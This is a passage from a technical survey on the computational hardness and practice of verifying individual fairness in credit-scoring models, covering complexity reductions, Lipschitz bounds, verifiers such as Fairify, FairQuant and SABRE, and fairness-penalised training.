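If the puzzle has a solution, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false gives a score of n. If it has none, every choice of inputs leaves at least one clause at zero, so the score never exceeds n − 1. Setting every input to 0.5 makes all signals zero, which gives a score of zero. The worst-case gap is therefore n when a solution exists and at most n − 1 otherwise, so a fairness check at δ = n − 0.5 determines whether the puzzle has a solution. Wurm treats any two inputs as similar, but ε = 0.5 is enough, for the same reason as in the team puzzle.

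The construction is easy to follow by hand with shorter clauses. The clauses "A or B", "not A or B" and "A or not B" are all true when A and B are both true, so the input (1, 1) scores 3 out of 3. If we add "not A or not B", no choice of truth values satisfies all four clauses, and no input scores more than 3 out of 4.

Approximate checking is also hard in general. Adding one more unit to the network changes the score to ReLU(old score − (n − 1)). If the puzzle has a solution, the new score reaches 1 for some input. Otherwise, it is zero everywhere. Even a rough method that could only distinguish a worst-case gap of 0 from a gap of 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

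These puzzles allow every feature to vary a little, but the narrower test, in which only the protected attribute may change, is also hard. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) proves that testing a classifier's fairness with respect to protected features is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in co-NP. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of alternative conditions covers every case.

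Suppose a lender approves everyone with a = 1, and approves people with a = 0 only if they meet at least one condition on a list, such as "homeowner with no defaults" or "tenant with five years in the same job". Changing the value of a never changes a decision if and only if every possible applicant meets at least one condition. With a long list and many yes-or-no features, finding an applicant who meets none of them is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

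### Lipschitz constants and approximations of them

A verifier might instead try to compute the model's smallest Lipschitz constant L, since the model is fair whenever Lε ≤ δ. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L is NP-hard too, even for networks with one hidden layer.

An example is the network f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x), where each aᵢ is a list of weights. Where a given set of units is on, the slope of f is the sum of their weight vectors. Under Euclidean distance, L is the length of the longest such sum. With the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (0, 3), the sum of all three is (1, 5), which has length 5.10. Leaving out the first gives a longer sum, (−2, 5), with length 5.39. Three vectors have only eight subsets, but a hundred have about 10³⁰. Finding the subset with the longest sum means maximising a convex quadratic over choices of 0 and 1, much as in the team puzzle.

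Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that approximating L is also hard. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. This result holds whether the distance between inputs is the sum of the differences on all features or the largest of those differences.

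The proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of people in which no two know each other, which is hard even to approximate. The network has one input per person, with a value near 1 if the person is in the group and near −1 if not. It also has one unit per person, which turns on only if that person is in the group and all their acquaintances are out. The units are scaled so that each one that is on adds 1 to the network's slope, which makes the steepest slope equal to the size of the largest such group.

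### Few features and narrow networks

A model with few features is manageable in one sense, as the table of pieces suggests. For a fixed number of features d and a fixed number of layers, going through all the pieces takes polynomial time, but d is in the exponent. For one hidden layer of n units, the number of pieces grows roughly as nᵈ.

With 1,000 units and 10 features, an algorithm whose time grew as 2ᵈ·n² would need about a billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for one whose time grew as nᵈ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an improvement is very unlikely for several basic questions about ReLU networks, including whether the output is ever positive and how large the Lipschitz constant is. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible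 method.

The usual NP-hardness proofs use one feature for each letter or person in the puzzle, so they don't show that checking is hard for networks with few features. Froese and colleagues instead encode a large puzzle in a few numbers. The puzzle is to choose one person from each of k groups so that all k know each other. The network has one input per group, and each person in the group is assigned a number that the input can take. Hidden units add to the output when an input exactly equals a person's number, and add more when two chosen people know each other.

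A hidden unit can respond only to a weighted sum of the inputs, so each sum of two codes must correspond to only one pair of people. Froese and colleagues therefore use codes such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, for which no two pairs have the same sum (10, for example, can only be 2 + 8). The output reaches its highest possible value if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise stays at least 1 below it. A final unit like the one added to Wurm's network turns this into a fairness check, in which the score is constant if there is no solution.

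Deep networks are hard to check even when the number of features is small and fixed. Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a single input when the number of layers can grow. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show that for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box leads to an output in a given region. They store a computer's memory in the digits of the inputs and use the layers to carry out the computer's steps, so a network with enough layers can check a proposed solution to any problem in NP.

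Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as the sigmoid does not make exact checking easier. Exact questions about such networks can involve equations, and whether any general algorithm can solve these equations depends on unproved hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues show that if the check allows a small tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer.

### Local checks are already hard

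Local robustness is hard to verify too, even though it fixes one input while individual fairness covers every pair. In Wurm's network, the input with 0.5 everywhere has a score of zero, and finding out whether any input within 0.5 of it has a score of n means solving the puzzle. The team puzzle also leads to a hard local question. Wurm proves that the local and global checks for ReLU networks are both co-NP-complete, so an algorithm for one can solve the other after a conversion that enlarges the problem only polynomially.

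For a given network, the global check takes more computation than the local one because it has twice as many unknowns and looser bounds on each unit. With 20 units, a local check may involve up to about a million on/off patterns, and a global check up to about a trillion combinations. But a local check of a 40-unit network may also involve up to about a trillion patterns. Local verification looks easier in practice partly because most units often stay on or stay off throughout a small neighbourhood.

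### Convex models

A lender could more reasonably hope to make checking easy by training a convex network. A network is convex in its inputs if all its units contribute positively to the output, and a convex function is easy to minimise because every local minimum is a global one.

The fairness check, however, maximises f(x) − f(x'), a difference of two convex functions. Choosing x' is easy because it means minimising f, but choosing x means maximising f, and a convex function over a box can have a local maximum at each of the box's 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of features. The usual guarantee that every local maximum is global requires f(x) − f(x') to be concave, meaning that it curves downwards or is straight in every direction. The first term then requires f to be concave and the second requires it to be convex, and only linear functions are both. John and colleagues also note that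 the optimisation problem is convex only in the linear case.

The team puzzle used a convex network with one hidden layer, but it needed one feature per person. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, August 2026) extends the hardness result to convex networks with few features. For networks of the form ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x) under Euclidean distance, deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Under standard assumptions, the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time must depend on the number of features.

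Their theorem applies to epsilon-delta fairness. These networks output 0 when all inputs are 0, and doubling every input doubles the output. Along the steepest direction, the output therefore rises from 0 to Lε over a distance of ε. The outputs for two points at most ε apart can't differ by more than that, so δmax(ε) = Lε. Computing the worst-case gap is therefore exactly as hard as computing L.

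Convexity helps in some cases. If the distance between applicants is the sum of their differences on all features, L is the largest absolute value that any component of a sum of weight vectors can have. For the three vectors above, the first component is at most 3 and at least −2, and the second is at most 5, from adding 2 and 3, so L is 5 and we don't need to try the subsets. Froese and colleagues prove that this case takes polynomial time for convex networks. When the distance is the largest difference on any feature, the time is exponential in the number of features but not in the number of units. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for the ℓp distances between these two, with any rational p above 1, L is hard to compute in the same way as for Euclidean distance.

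Approximation is also more promising for convex networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana note that for any fixed accuracy, such as 1%, existing algorithms estimate L in a running time whose exponent of n does not depend on the number of features. But they prove that the running time must grow steeply as the required accuracy increases. An approximation might be enough for a lender with ten features if its gap is well below δ, but might not be if the gap is very close to δ.

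### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm is correct for every network, but particular networks can still be easy to check. The toy model, for example, took only a few lines of algebra. If a network has no connection from the protected attribute, its wiring is enough to prove that the attribute has no effect. *Correct-By-Construction* reports trained neural networks with formal proofs that sensitive features never affect their predictions.

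Small networks can also be checked exactly, whatever their weights. With 10 units, a pair has at most 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, and a computer can solve that many small linear programs. There is no particular reason to expect a larger network trained on loan records to contain a difficult logic puzzle, and Jordan and Dimakis note that mixed-integer solvers usually finish much faster than in the worst case.

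A lender could deliberately make its model hard to check by choosing a solution first, building a 3-SAT puzzle around it, and adding the resulting network to the model. The lender would then know a violating pair that an auditor could find only by solving the puzzle. Worst-case hardness does not guarantee that puzzles made this way are hard, and cryptographers rely on stronger assumptions for that. Still, a regulator should worry more about the worst case when the model's maker has a reason to hide violations.

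All these results assume at least that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for checking ReLU networks exists, although it might still be too slow to use. The results about few features assume more than P ≠ NP, either the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a weaker conjecture that follows from it.

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be fast on every ReLU network, always reach an answer and always be right. A verifier can still have any two of these properties. It can check every linear piece of the network, which takes too long for some networks, or it can use quick upper bounds, which sometimes leave it unable to decide. John and colleagues use upper bounds for polynomial scores, so their verifier is right whenever it reports that a model is fair, but it may leave some fair models undecided. A verifier can also search for a violation and report "fair" if it finds none,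 which is fast and always gives an answer, but some of the models it approves will be unfair.

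## How verifiers work and what they have certified

Most verifiers for individual fairness analyze two copies of the model together, as in the combined network F for the toy loan model. They use the similarity metric to restrict the inputs to similar pairs, then compute an upper bound on how far apart the outputs can be. Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute this bound. A tighter bound takes longer to compute, so the choice of method affects how large a model a verifier can handle and how often it ends without a verdict.

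### Two copies of the model

Khedr and Shoukry call the combined model a product network. If a layer of the original network multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, the corresponding layer of the product network multiplies its inputs by a larger matrix, with W in the top left and bottom right corners and zeros elsewhere. The two copies of the original network process x and x' separately until a final layer compares their outputs.

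The two inputs also have to stay similar. An optimisation problem can express this with only inequalities such as |xᵢ − xᵢ'| ≤ εᵢ. But some network verifiers accept only a lower and an upper bound for each input variable, so they cannot handle a condition that links one variable to another. Boetius and Leue therefore add a small helper network that generates pairs of similar inputs.

For the toy loan model at ε = 0.01, the helper would take a capacity x between 0 and 1, a shift t between −0.01 and 0.01, and two values of the protected attribute. It passes x to one copy and x + t, clipped to the range 0 to 1, to the other. The clipping needs only two ReLU units, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals 0 when z is below 0, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. The helper can produce every similar pair and no others. An ordinary verifier can then check the helper and the two copies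 as a single network.

As it runs, a verifier can track two numbers: the largest output difference it has found for a similar pair, and an upper bound it has proved for all similar pairs. If the largest difference found is more than δ, the model is unfair. If the upper bound is at most δ, the model is fair. Otherwise, the verifier has to keep working or report that it could not decide.

### A false alarm from a single unit

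Most of the difficulty in a ReLU network comes from units that may be on or off. Suppose a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Four inequalities and a switch s, which must be 0 or 1, describe its output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

These constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Two copies of a network with N such units need 2N switches, so the check is a mixed-integer linear program with up to 2²ᴺ switch settings.

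Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 turns this into an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. The price is that y no longer has to be the unit's real output. It only has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU graph and many points not on it. The solver in CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry's system, uses this relaxation.

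Suppose a lender's score is ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is a capacity between 0 and 1, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Similar applicants' scores differ by at most 0.1, which is less than δ, so the model is fair. But in the relaxed problem, the upper limit on the score is x/2. An applicant with capacity 0.6 can have a score of 0.3, while a similar applicant with capacity 0.5 has a score of 0. The maximum difference in the relaxed problem is therefore 0.3, which exceeds δ and looks like a violation.

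The verifier can test this by running the real model on both applicants. Their scores are 0.1 and 0, which differ by less than 0.2, so this was a false alarm. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the higher-scoring applicant's unit is on. If x is at least 0.5, the unit is on, the score is exactly x − 0.5, and the largest difference is 0.1. If x is at most 0.5, the score is exactly 0, so this applicant cannot outscore anyone. The difference is below 0.2 in both cases, which proves the model is fair.

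Repeating these steps is called branch and bound. The verifier relaxes the problem, tests the worst pair it finds, and splits any case that it can neither prove nor refute. It never needs to split a case whose limit is already at most δ, so it usually examines far fewer than 2²ᴺ cases, though still too many for some networks.

### Linear and kernel models

John and colleagues built verifiers for simpler models than neural networks. Their general procedure has four steps:

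1. Pick some features with few possible values, such as yes-or-no answers, and list every combination of values that two similar applicants could have for them.
2. If the problem is still too hard, let the remaining whole-number features take fractional values.
3. For each combination, compute a limit on how far one applicant can outscore the other.
4. If every limit is at most δ, report that the model is fair. Otherwise, look for a real pair that reaches the limit.

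Allowing fractions can't lead to a false verdict of "fair", because it only adds pairs to the comparison. But it can produce a violating pair in which someone has missed 2.5 payments, and the verifier has to discard such pairs.

For a linear score, a mixed-integer linear program gives an exact answer. For a linear model that outputs labels, John and colleagues multiply the two applicants' logits, g(x) and g(x'), and look for a negative product, which means that the labels differ. This product is a quadratic that curves downwards in some directions, so it is not convex and is harder to minimise than a convex one. They wrongly describe it as positive semi-definite. The quadratic is also unnecessary, because the labels differ when g(x) ≥ 0 and g(x') < 0, and both inequalities are linear. A verifier can therefore minimise g(x') over all similar pairs with g(x) ≥ 0, and a violating pair exists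 exactly when the minimum is negative.

**Polynomial scores.** John and colleagues also verify kernel models, which score an applicant by comparing them with stored training examples. With a polynomial kernel, the score is a polynomial in the applicant's features. To limit the difference between two such scores, they use the fact that a square is never negative. Take an invented score f(x) = 0.2 + 0.8x(1 − x), where x is between 0 and 1. To prove that no two scores differ by more than 0.2, it is enough to write

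0.2 − (f(x) − f(x')) = 0.2(1 − 2x)² + 0.8x'(1 − x')

The first term on the right is a square, so it can't be negative. The second can't be negative either, because x' is between 0 and 1. The second term can also be written with squares, since x'(1 − x') equals (1 − x')²·x' + x'²·(1 − x').

A computer can search for expressions of this kind, called sum-of-squares proofs, up to a chosen degree. If it finds none for the target, it reports the best limit it can prove. Raising the degree brings this limit closer to the true maximum, but there is no known way to tell in advance what degree is enough. The search also grows quickly with the degree and the number of features. Proofs for two models took about half a minute each on a dataset with 10 features, and well over an hour each on a dataset with 20.

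With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, each stored example raises or lowers an applicant's score, and its effect shrinks as the applicant gets further from it. For every pair of stored examples with opposite effects, the verifier searches the region near both. It ignores inputs whose scores are very close to zero.

In each region it minimises a weighted sum of squared distances instead of the score difference. This is an easier problem, but the pair that minimises the sum need not be the pair with the largest score difference. "Fair" verdicts for these models therefore look less secure than those for linear models. A violating pair is still good evidence, since anyone can check it by running the model.

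John and colleagues ran the three verifiers on 24 models trained on four datasets about credit, income and fraud. A model counted as fair if it gave the same label to any two applicants who differed only in protected attributes.

| Kind of score | Fair | Unfair | Undecided | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 seconds to 3.8 minutes |
| Polynomial kernel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 seconds to 78 minutes |
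| RBF kernel | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 seconds to 28 minutes |

They trained half of the models after setting every protected attribute in the training data to zero. All four linear models trained this way were fair, because training that penalises large weights gives no weight to a feature that is always zero. But two of the four RBF models were unfair. A nonzero value of the attribute moves an applicant further from every stored example, which changes the score even though the attribute never varied in training.

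Two of the undecided polynomial models were also trained on data with the attribute set to zero. A polynomial kernel multiplies each of an applicant's features by the corresponding feature of a stored example, so an attribute that is zero in every example cannot affect the score. Both models must therefore have been fair, but the verifier could not prove it.

### Piecewise-linear bounds on neural networks

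Benussi and colleagues extended the optimisation approach to neural networks and to scores. They compute the range of inputs that each unit can receive anywhere in X. They then bound each unit's activation function above and below with straight segments, write the similarity metric as linear inequalities, and give the resulting mixed-integer linear program to a standard solver.

ReLU units need no approximation, but the sigmoid does. Between 0 and 1 the sigmoid curves downwards, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies below it and its tangent at 0.5 lies above it. The gap between these two lines is at most 0.009. Where the sigmoid curves upwards, the tangent is the lower bound and the joining line is the upper one. Using more segments narrows the gap, and switches in the program select the segment that applies. With 32 grid points the largest error was around 0.00001, so approximating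 the sigmoid adds very little to the final limit.

Under the Mahalanobis distance, the inputs within ε of a given input form an ellipsoid, whose curved surface is harder to write as linear inequalities than separate thresholds for each feature. Benussi and colleagues rotate the axes to line up with the ellipsoid and then enclose it in a box. The box lets two inputs differ along axis i by at most ε/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the weight the metric gives that axis.

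Every pair within distance ε satisfies these box constraints, as a proof of fairness requires. One step in the published proof instead states the converse, that every pair in the box is similar. This is false, because with two axes of weight 1 and ε = 0.1, a pair at a corner of the box is 0.141 apart. The final program is also printed with ε² where the derivation gives ε. At ε = 0.2, using ε² would make the box a fifth of the correct width and exclude many similar pairs, so implementations should use ε.

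The box can make the limit much too high when there are many features. With 36 axes of weight 1, a corner is 6ε from the centre. At ε = 0.25, the verifier may therefore compare the model's outputs for inputs up to 1.5 apart, even though only inputs within 0.25 of each other count as similar.

An embedding metric that compares embeddings feature by feature does not need a box of this kind. The embedding is itself a network, so its units can go into the same program. Benussi and colleagues did this with their ten-neuron embedding and still obtained useful limits.

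The solver uses branch and bound, which computes an upper and a lower limit on the program's maximum, δ*, and tightens them as it runs. A user can stop it at any time and keep the upper limit. Because the program covers every similar pair and sometimes more, δ* is at least as large as the worst-case gap, δmax, so any upper limit on δ* is also an upper limit on δmax.

The lower limit, unlike the upper one, may not hold for the network itself. If the solver shows that δ* is at least 0.3, the true gap could still be 0.25, since the program may have used a score slightly above the sigmoid or a pair from a corner of the box. To show that the model is unfair at δ = 0.25, the verifier would have to find a pair, check its distance and run the real network on it. The published theorem blurs this distinction because it defines δ* as the difference between the network's real scores for the worst pair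 in the program, whereas the guarantee holds for the program's own maximum.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks on four datasets covering income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. The prepared data had between 40 and 144 features. They removed the protected attributes before training networks with one to four layers and 8 to 64 units per layer. For each network, they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and stopped the solver after 180 seconds.

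The certified gap grew with ε, and at ε = 0.25 it was above 0.5 for every network. Benussi and colleagues conclude that similar people could fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cut-off, and that removing protected attributes is generally not enough for fairness. The second conclusion is plausible. The first is not proven, because a certified gap is an upper limit, and a value above 0.5 does not show that any two similar people actually fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

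The certified gap tended to shrink as they added layers. They suggest that a deeper network may depend less on the exact value of any one feature and more on combinations of features. The method itself is unlikely to have caused the decrease, because adding layers usually loosens the bounds, which would have increased the certified gap.

Benussi and colleagues also trained six networks of increasing size on the crime data, each with two hidden layers. The largest had 2,048 units per layer, or about 4.4 million weights. After three minutes, the solver still gave an upper bound low enough to be informative, though the bounds seemed to rise with network size. The researchers attribute this rise to the time limit, since larger networks make the optimization problem harder to solve. Each input in this dataset describes a community instead of a person, so the result shows what size of network the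 method can handle but provides little evidence about the treatment of individuals.

### Dividing the input space

Another way to tighten the limits is to divide X into regions and check each one separately, because fewer units can be either on or off within a small region. The results also show where in X the model is fair, which a single verdict for all of X does not.

CertiFair makes one region for each combination of categorical features, such as occupation and marital status. Khedr and Shoukry tested networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 each for the German credit dataset. The table gives the share of regions with no violating pair for networks trained in the ordinary way, under two definitions of similarity.

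| Dataset | Only protected attributes may differ | Numerical features may also differ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| US census income | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| German credit | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| COMPAS | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Law school | 34.2% | 6.9% |

The percentages in the last column should be no higher than those in the middle one, because letting numerical features differ can only add pairs to the comparison. The census figures break this rule, so they probably come from different networks or from incomplete searches.

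The highest possible value in the last column is also low, because CertiFair checks labels with no tolerance. By the boundary argument, a region where numerical features vary continuously can pass only if everyone in it gets the same label. A figure of 6.4% therefore reflects how often the network ignores the numerical features more than how fairly it uses them.

**Removing units that are always off.** Biswas and Rajan first ran a constraint solver on 25 whole trained networks. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models, and the rest from earlier research. The solver had 30 hours per network and produced an answer for only one. Cutting X into boxes did not help on its own, because the solver still had to analyze the whole network for each box.

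Their tool, Fairify, therefore simplifies the network separately for each box:

1. It works out the highest possible input to each unit, by combining positive weights with the highest values from the layer before and negative weights with the lowest.
2. If the result is zero or less, the unit is off throughout the box, and Fairify deletes it.
3. For each unit that remains uncertain, it asks the solver whether the unit can ever turn on, using only the ranges of the layer before.
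4. It gives two copies of the smaller network to the solver and looks for a violating pair.

In the toy loan model, both ReLU units are off throughout the box of capacities from 0 to 0.4. Deleting them leaves the score 0.2 + 0.05a, which never reaches 0.5, so the model refuses everyone in the box and is fair there. Only boxes that overlap the slope between 0.50 and 0.55 still have a unit that could be on or off.

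If the solver times out, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off for 1,000 simulated applicants and look unlikely to turn on. Those units might still turn on for other applicants, so the verdict then applies only to the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that a developer could use the smaller network instead of the original. But each box has its own smaller network, so the developer would have to deploy many networks and choose among them for each applicant.

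With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violating pairs in 19 of the 25 networks and left six undecided. *Correct-By-Construction* cites this run as producing no fair classifier. Biswas and Rajan call the 19 networks "verified" because the tool reached a verdict on each, but every verdict was "unfair". With an hour per network and smaller boxes, Fairify found violations in three of the remaining six.

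The results for individual boxes are less one-sided. In the 30-minute runs, Fairify tried 3,020 boxes and found 1,735 fair and 1,151 unfair, leaving 134 undecided. Forty-eight of these verdicts came after Fairify used the simulated applicants to guide its pruning. Fairify never tried most of the boxes. For every census network, it reached a verdict on less than 5% of the 16,000 boxes, but it reached a verdict on every box for three small networks.

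| Data | Units in the network | Fair boxes | Unfair boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 35 | 354 | 156 |
| German credit | 23 | 6 | 195 |
| German credit | 24 | 199 | 2 |

The two credit networks are nearly the same size and both are unfair, but one has violations almost everywhere and the other has them in only two of 201 boxes. A lender could send applicants in those two boxes to a human reviewer, or look for the cause of the violations in the training data.

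The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to check. On one bank marketing network with 117 units, deletion removed an average of 96% of the units per box, and Fairify returned a conclusive result for 135 of the 139 boxes it tried. On a census network with 40 units in more layers, deletion removed only 11%, and Fairify returned no conclusive result for any of the nine boxes it tried.

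Some violating pairs describe unlikely people. In one census network, Fairify found a violating pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in a protected attribute. Biswas and Rajan also restricted the checks to particular groups, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and every network that got a verdict was still unfair.

Fairify fixes its boxes before it starts, whereas *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) divides a region only when it can't decide whether the whole region is fair. *FairQuant* also replaces the constraint solver with a faster calculation of the network's output range under each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lead to the same label, the region is fair.

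Where it can, FairQuant stores each range as a formula in the input features instead of as two numbers. Suppose two units both output x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. If the verifier stores only the range 0 to 1 for each output, it computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. If it stores the formulas, it computes x − x, which is exactly 0.

Kim, Wang and Wang illustrate the method with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and zero to five years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. FairQuant first analyzes all 30 pairs together, and the result is inconclusive. It then separates interview scores of 4 and 5 from the rest and proves all 12 of those pairs fair. Next it separates a score of 3 and proves six more pairs fair, so after two divisions it has certified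 60% of the pairs. One of the remaining pairs is a violation, in which a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets a positive label and a man with the same score and experience does not.

A percentage like this is a guaranteed minimum, since an undecided region may also be fair. FairQuant reports a region as unfair only when every pair in it gets different labels, so it reports most unfair models as "undecided" with a percentage. The percentage can't reach 100% for a useful model with real-valued features. A region that contains the decision boundary has applicants with both labels, and dividing it always leaves a smaller region that also contains the boundary, even if the protected attribute has no effect.

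In tests on bank marketing data and three of CertiFair's four kinds of data (all but law school), FairQuant often finished in seconds. Fairify often ran out of time after 30 minutes, having certified none of X or only a tiny part of it. It could certify only networks with up to 100 units. Kim, Wang and Wang also ran α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on two merged copies of each network. It found violations within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

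### Tracking the difference between the copies

Most of the methods above compare the two copies only at the end, which wastes information, because similar applicants produce similar values in every layer. Bounding the difference between the copies unit by unit, which gave the exact gap for the toy model, makes use of this. RaVeN, a verifier from 2024 that Fukuda and colleagues describe and build on, works in this way:

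1. At the input, each feature differs by at most ε.
2. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the differences get multiplied by the same weights. Any constant that the layer adds is the same in both copies and cancels.
3. At a ReLU unit, the difference keeps its sign or becomes zero, and never grows. If the unit is off in both copies the difference is zero, and if it is on in both the difference is unchanged.
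4. At the output, the verifier compares the largest possible difference with δ.

For the score ReLU(x − 0.5) at ε = 0.1, this immediately gives a limit of 0.1, whereas relaxing each copy separately gave 0.3.

The method can still raise false alarms. If the difference at a unit's input can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, RaVeN uses two straight lines to bound the difference at its output. Equal inputs must give equal outputs, but the lines allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.05. Such errors build up across units and layers.

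SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, adds splitting. It picks a unit and treats separately the cases where the first copy has the larger input there and where the second does. If the first copy's input is larger, its output must be at least as large as the second copy's, and larger by no more than the difference between the inputs. Equal inputs therefore give equal outputs. To choose the next unit, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final limit.

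These splits do not determine whether a unit is on or off. If a unit is off in both copies, its outputs in the two copies are equal, but the case above still allows them to differ. Some false alarms can therefore remain after every split, so SABRE may fail to prove that a model meets the condition even with unlimited time.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. SABRE ran only on the problems that RaVeN had not solved.

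| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

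SABRE increased the number of solved problems from 115 to 319, but 498 remained unsolved. On the aircraft networks, SABRE solved 67 of the problems that RaVeN had missed, while the older kind of split, into on and off, solved 12. On the photographs, the older split solved more overall, 28 compared with SABRE's 23. At the smallest ε it solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5, but at the largest it solved 4 and SABRE solved 8.

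All 817 problems concern robustness and use the ℓ∞ distance, and none has a protected attribute that may change freely. The image problems cover only a small part of the input space. Each is limited to pairs of images whose pixels are all within 12 brightness levels, out of 256, of those in one reference image. An equivalent test for a lender would cover only applicants much like one existing customer.

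Letting a protected attribute change freely would make the differences inside the network larger. The results on photographs suggest that SABRE's splits might then have an advantage over on-off splits, but larger differences also make a problem harder to solve with either kind of split.

### How large a model can be certified

The largest network in these tests had 9,518 neurons, but network size alone is a poor measure of what a verifier can do, because the tests covered different regions and gave different kinds of verdict. SABRE's results for that network hold only near particular images. Benussi and colleagues' limit for a network with 4,096 hidden units holds over the whole input space, but it is a limit on the difference in scores and may be well above the true difference. Biswas and Rajan checked whether similar people always get the same label anywhere in X. Only three networks, each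 with 35 units or fewer, received a verdict in every box, and all three were unfair.

Certifying a score is more practical than certifying a label because a solver that runs out of time can still report an upper limit. A verifier that checks labels with no tolerance may be able to report only that a region is undecided. A lender that wants a guarantee for its whole input space should therefore start with a limit on scores, then use exact label checks to find which groups of applicants a violation affects.

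The 25 networks in Biswas and Rajan's collection have between 10 and 318 units, which suggests that people often use small networks for data about loans, income and bank customers. Proving limits on scores is already feasible for networks of that size. Other researchers have monitored the fairness of much larger networks while they were in use. Those networks have more than 350 million parameters, far more than any network in these tests.

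## Training and repairing models to satisfy the condition

A lender that runs a verifier on an ordinarily trained network will often learn only that it is unfair, as Biswas and Rajan found for most of the networks they checked. Correcting the scores of one violating pair rarely helps, because the same weights produce many other scores. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks that satisfy the condition, or to change the weights of trained networks until the networks satisfy it.

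Some methods prove the condition for every pair in X, and some prove it only around particular people in the data. Others only make violations smaller or rarer, so the lender still has to run a verifier afterwards.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest method is to delete the protected attribute from the model's inputs. If similar applicants differ only in that attribute, this guarantees fairness for every similar pair, even at δ = 0, with no extra computation.

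The guarantee no longer holds when other features can vary under the metric. Deleting the term 0.05a from the toy loan model lowers δmax(0.01) only from 0.17 to 0.12, because the score still has a slope of 12.

Under the sensitive-subspace metric, which ignores differences that predict the protected attribute, deleting that attribute can fail even at ε = 0. In the earlier example, the direction that predicted sex had components of 0.6 in income and 0.8 in length of employment. Suppose the model uses only these two features, both running from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.2 + 0.3·income + 0.3·employment. One applicant has 0.1 on both features, and another has an income of 0.7 and employment of 0.9. They differ by (0.6, 0.8), which the metric ignores, so their distance is zero, but they score 0.26 and 0.68.

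To give all such pairs equal scores, a linear model needs weights on income and employment in the ratio 0.8 to −0.6. The lender would then have to mark applicants down for either a higher income or a longer time in work. If higher income and longer employment both predict repayment, this would make the scores much less accurate.

### Penalising the worst neighbour

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit past records. Benussi and colleagues add a fairness penalty. For each training applicant xᵢ with known outcome yᵢ, they minimise

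λ·L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1 − λ)·|f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|

where L is the ordinary loss and xᵢ* is the similar input whose score differs most from that of xᵢ. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. They kept it at 1 for the first half of training and then lowered it to 0.5.

In a toy example, an applicant with capacity 0.52 and a = 0 scores 0.44 and later repays. At ε = 0.05, the worst neighbour has capacity 0.55 and a = 1 and scores 0.85. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.44), or about 0.82, and the score difference is 0.41. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss is about 0.62, and the next update changes the weights to reduce it.

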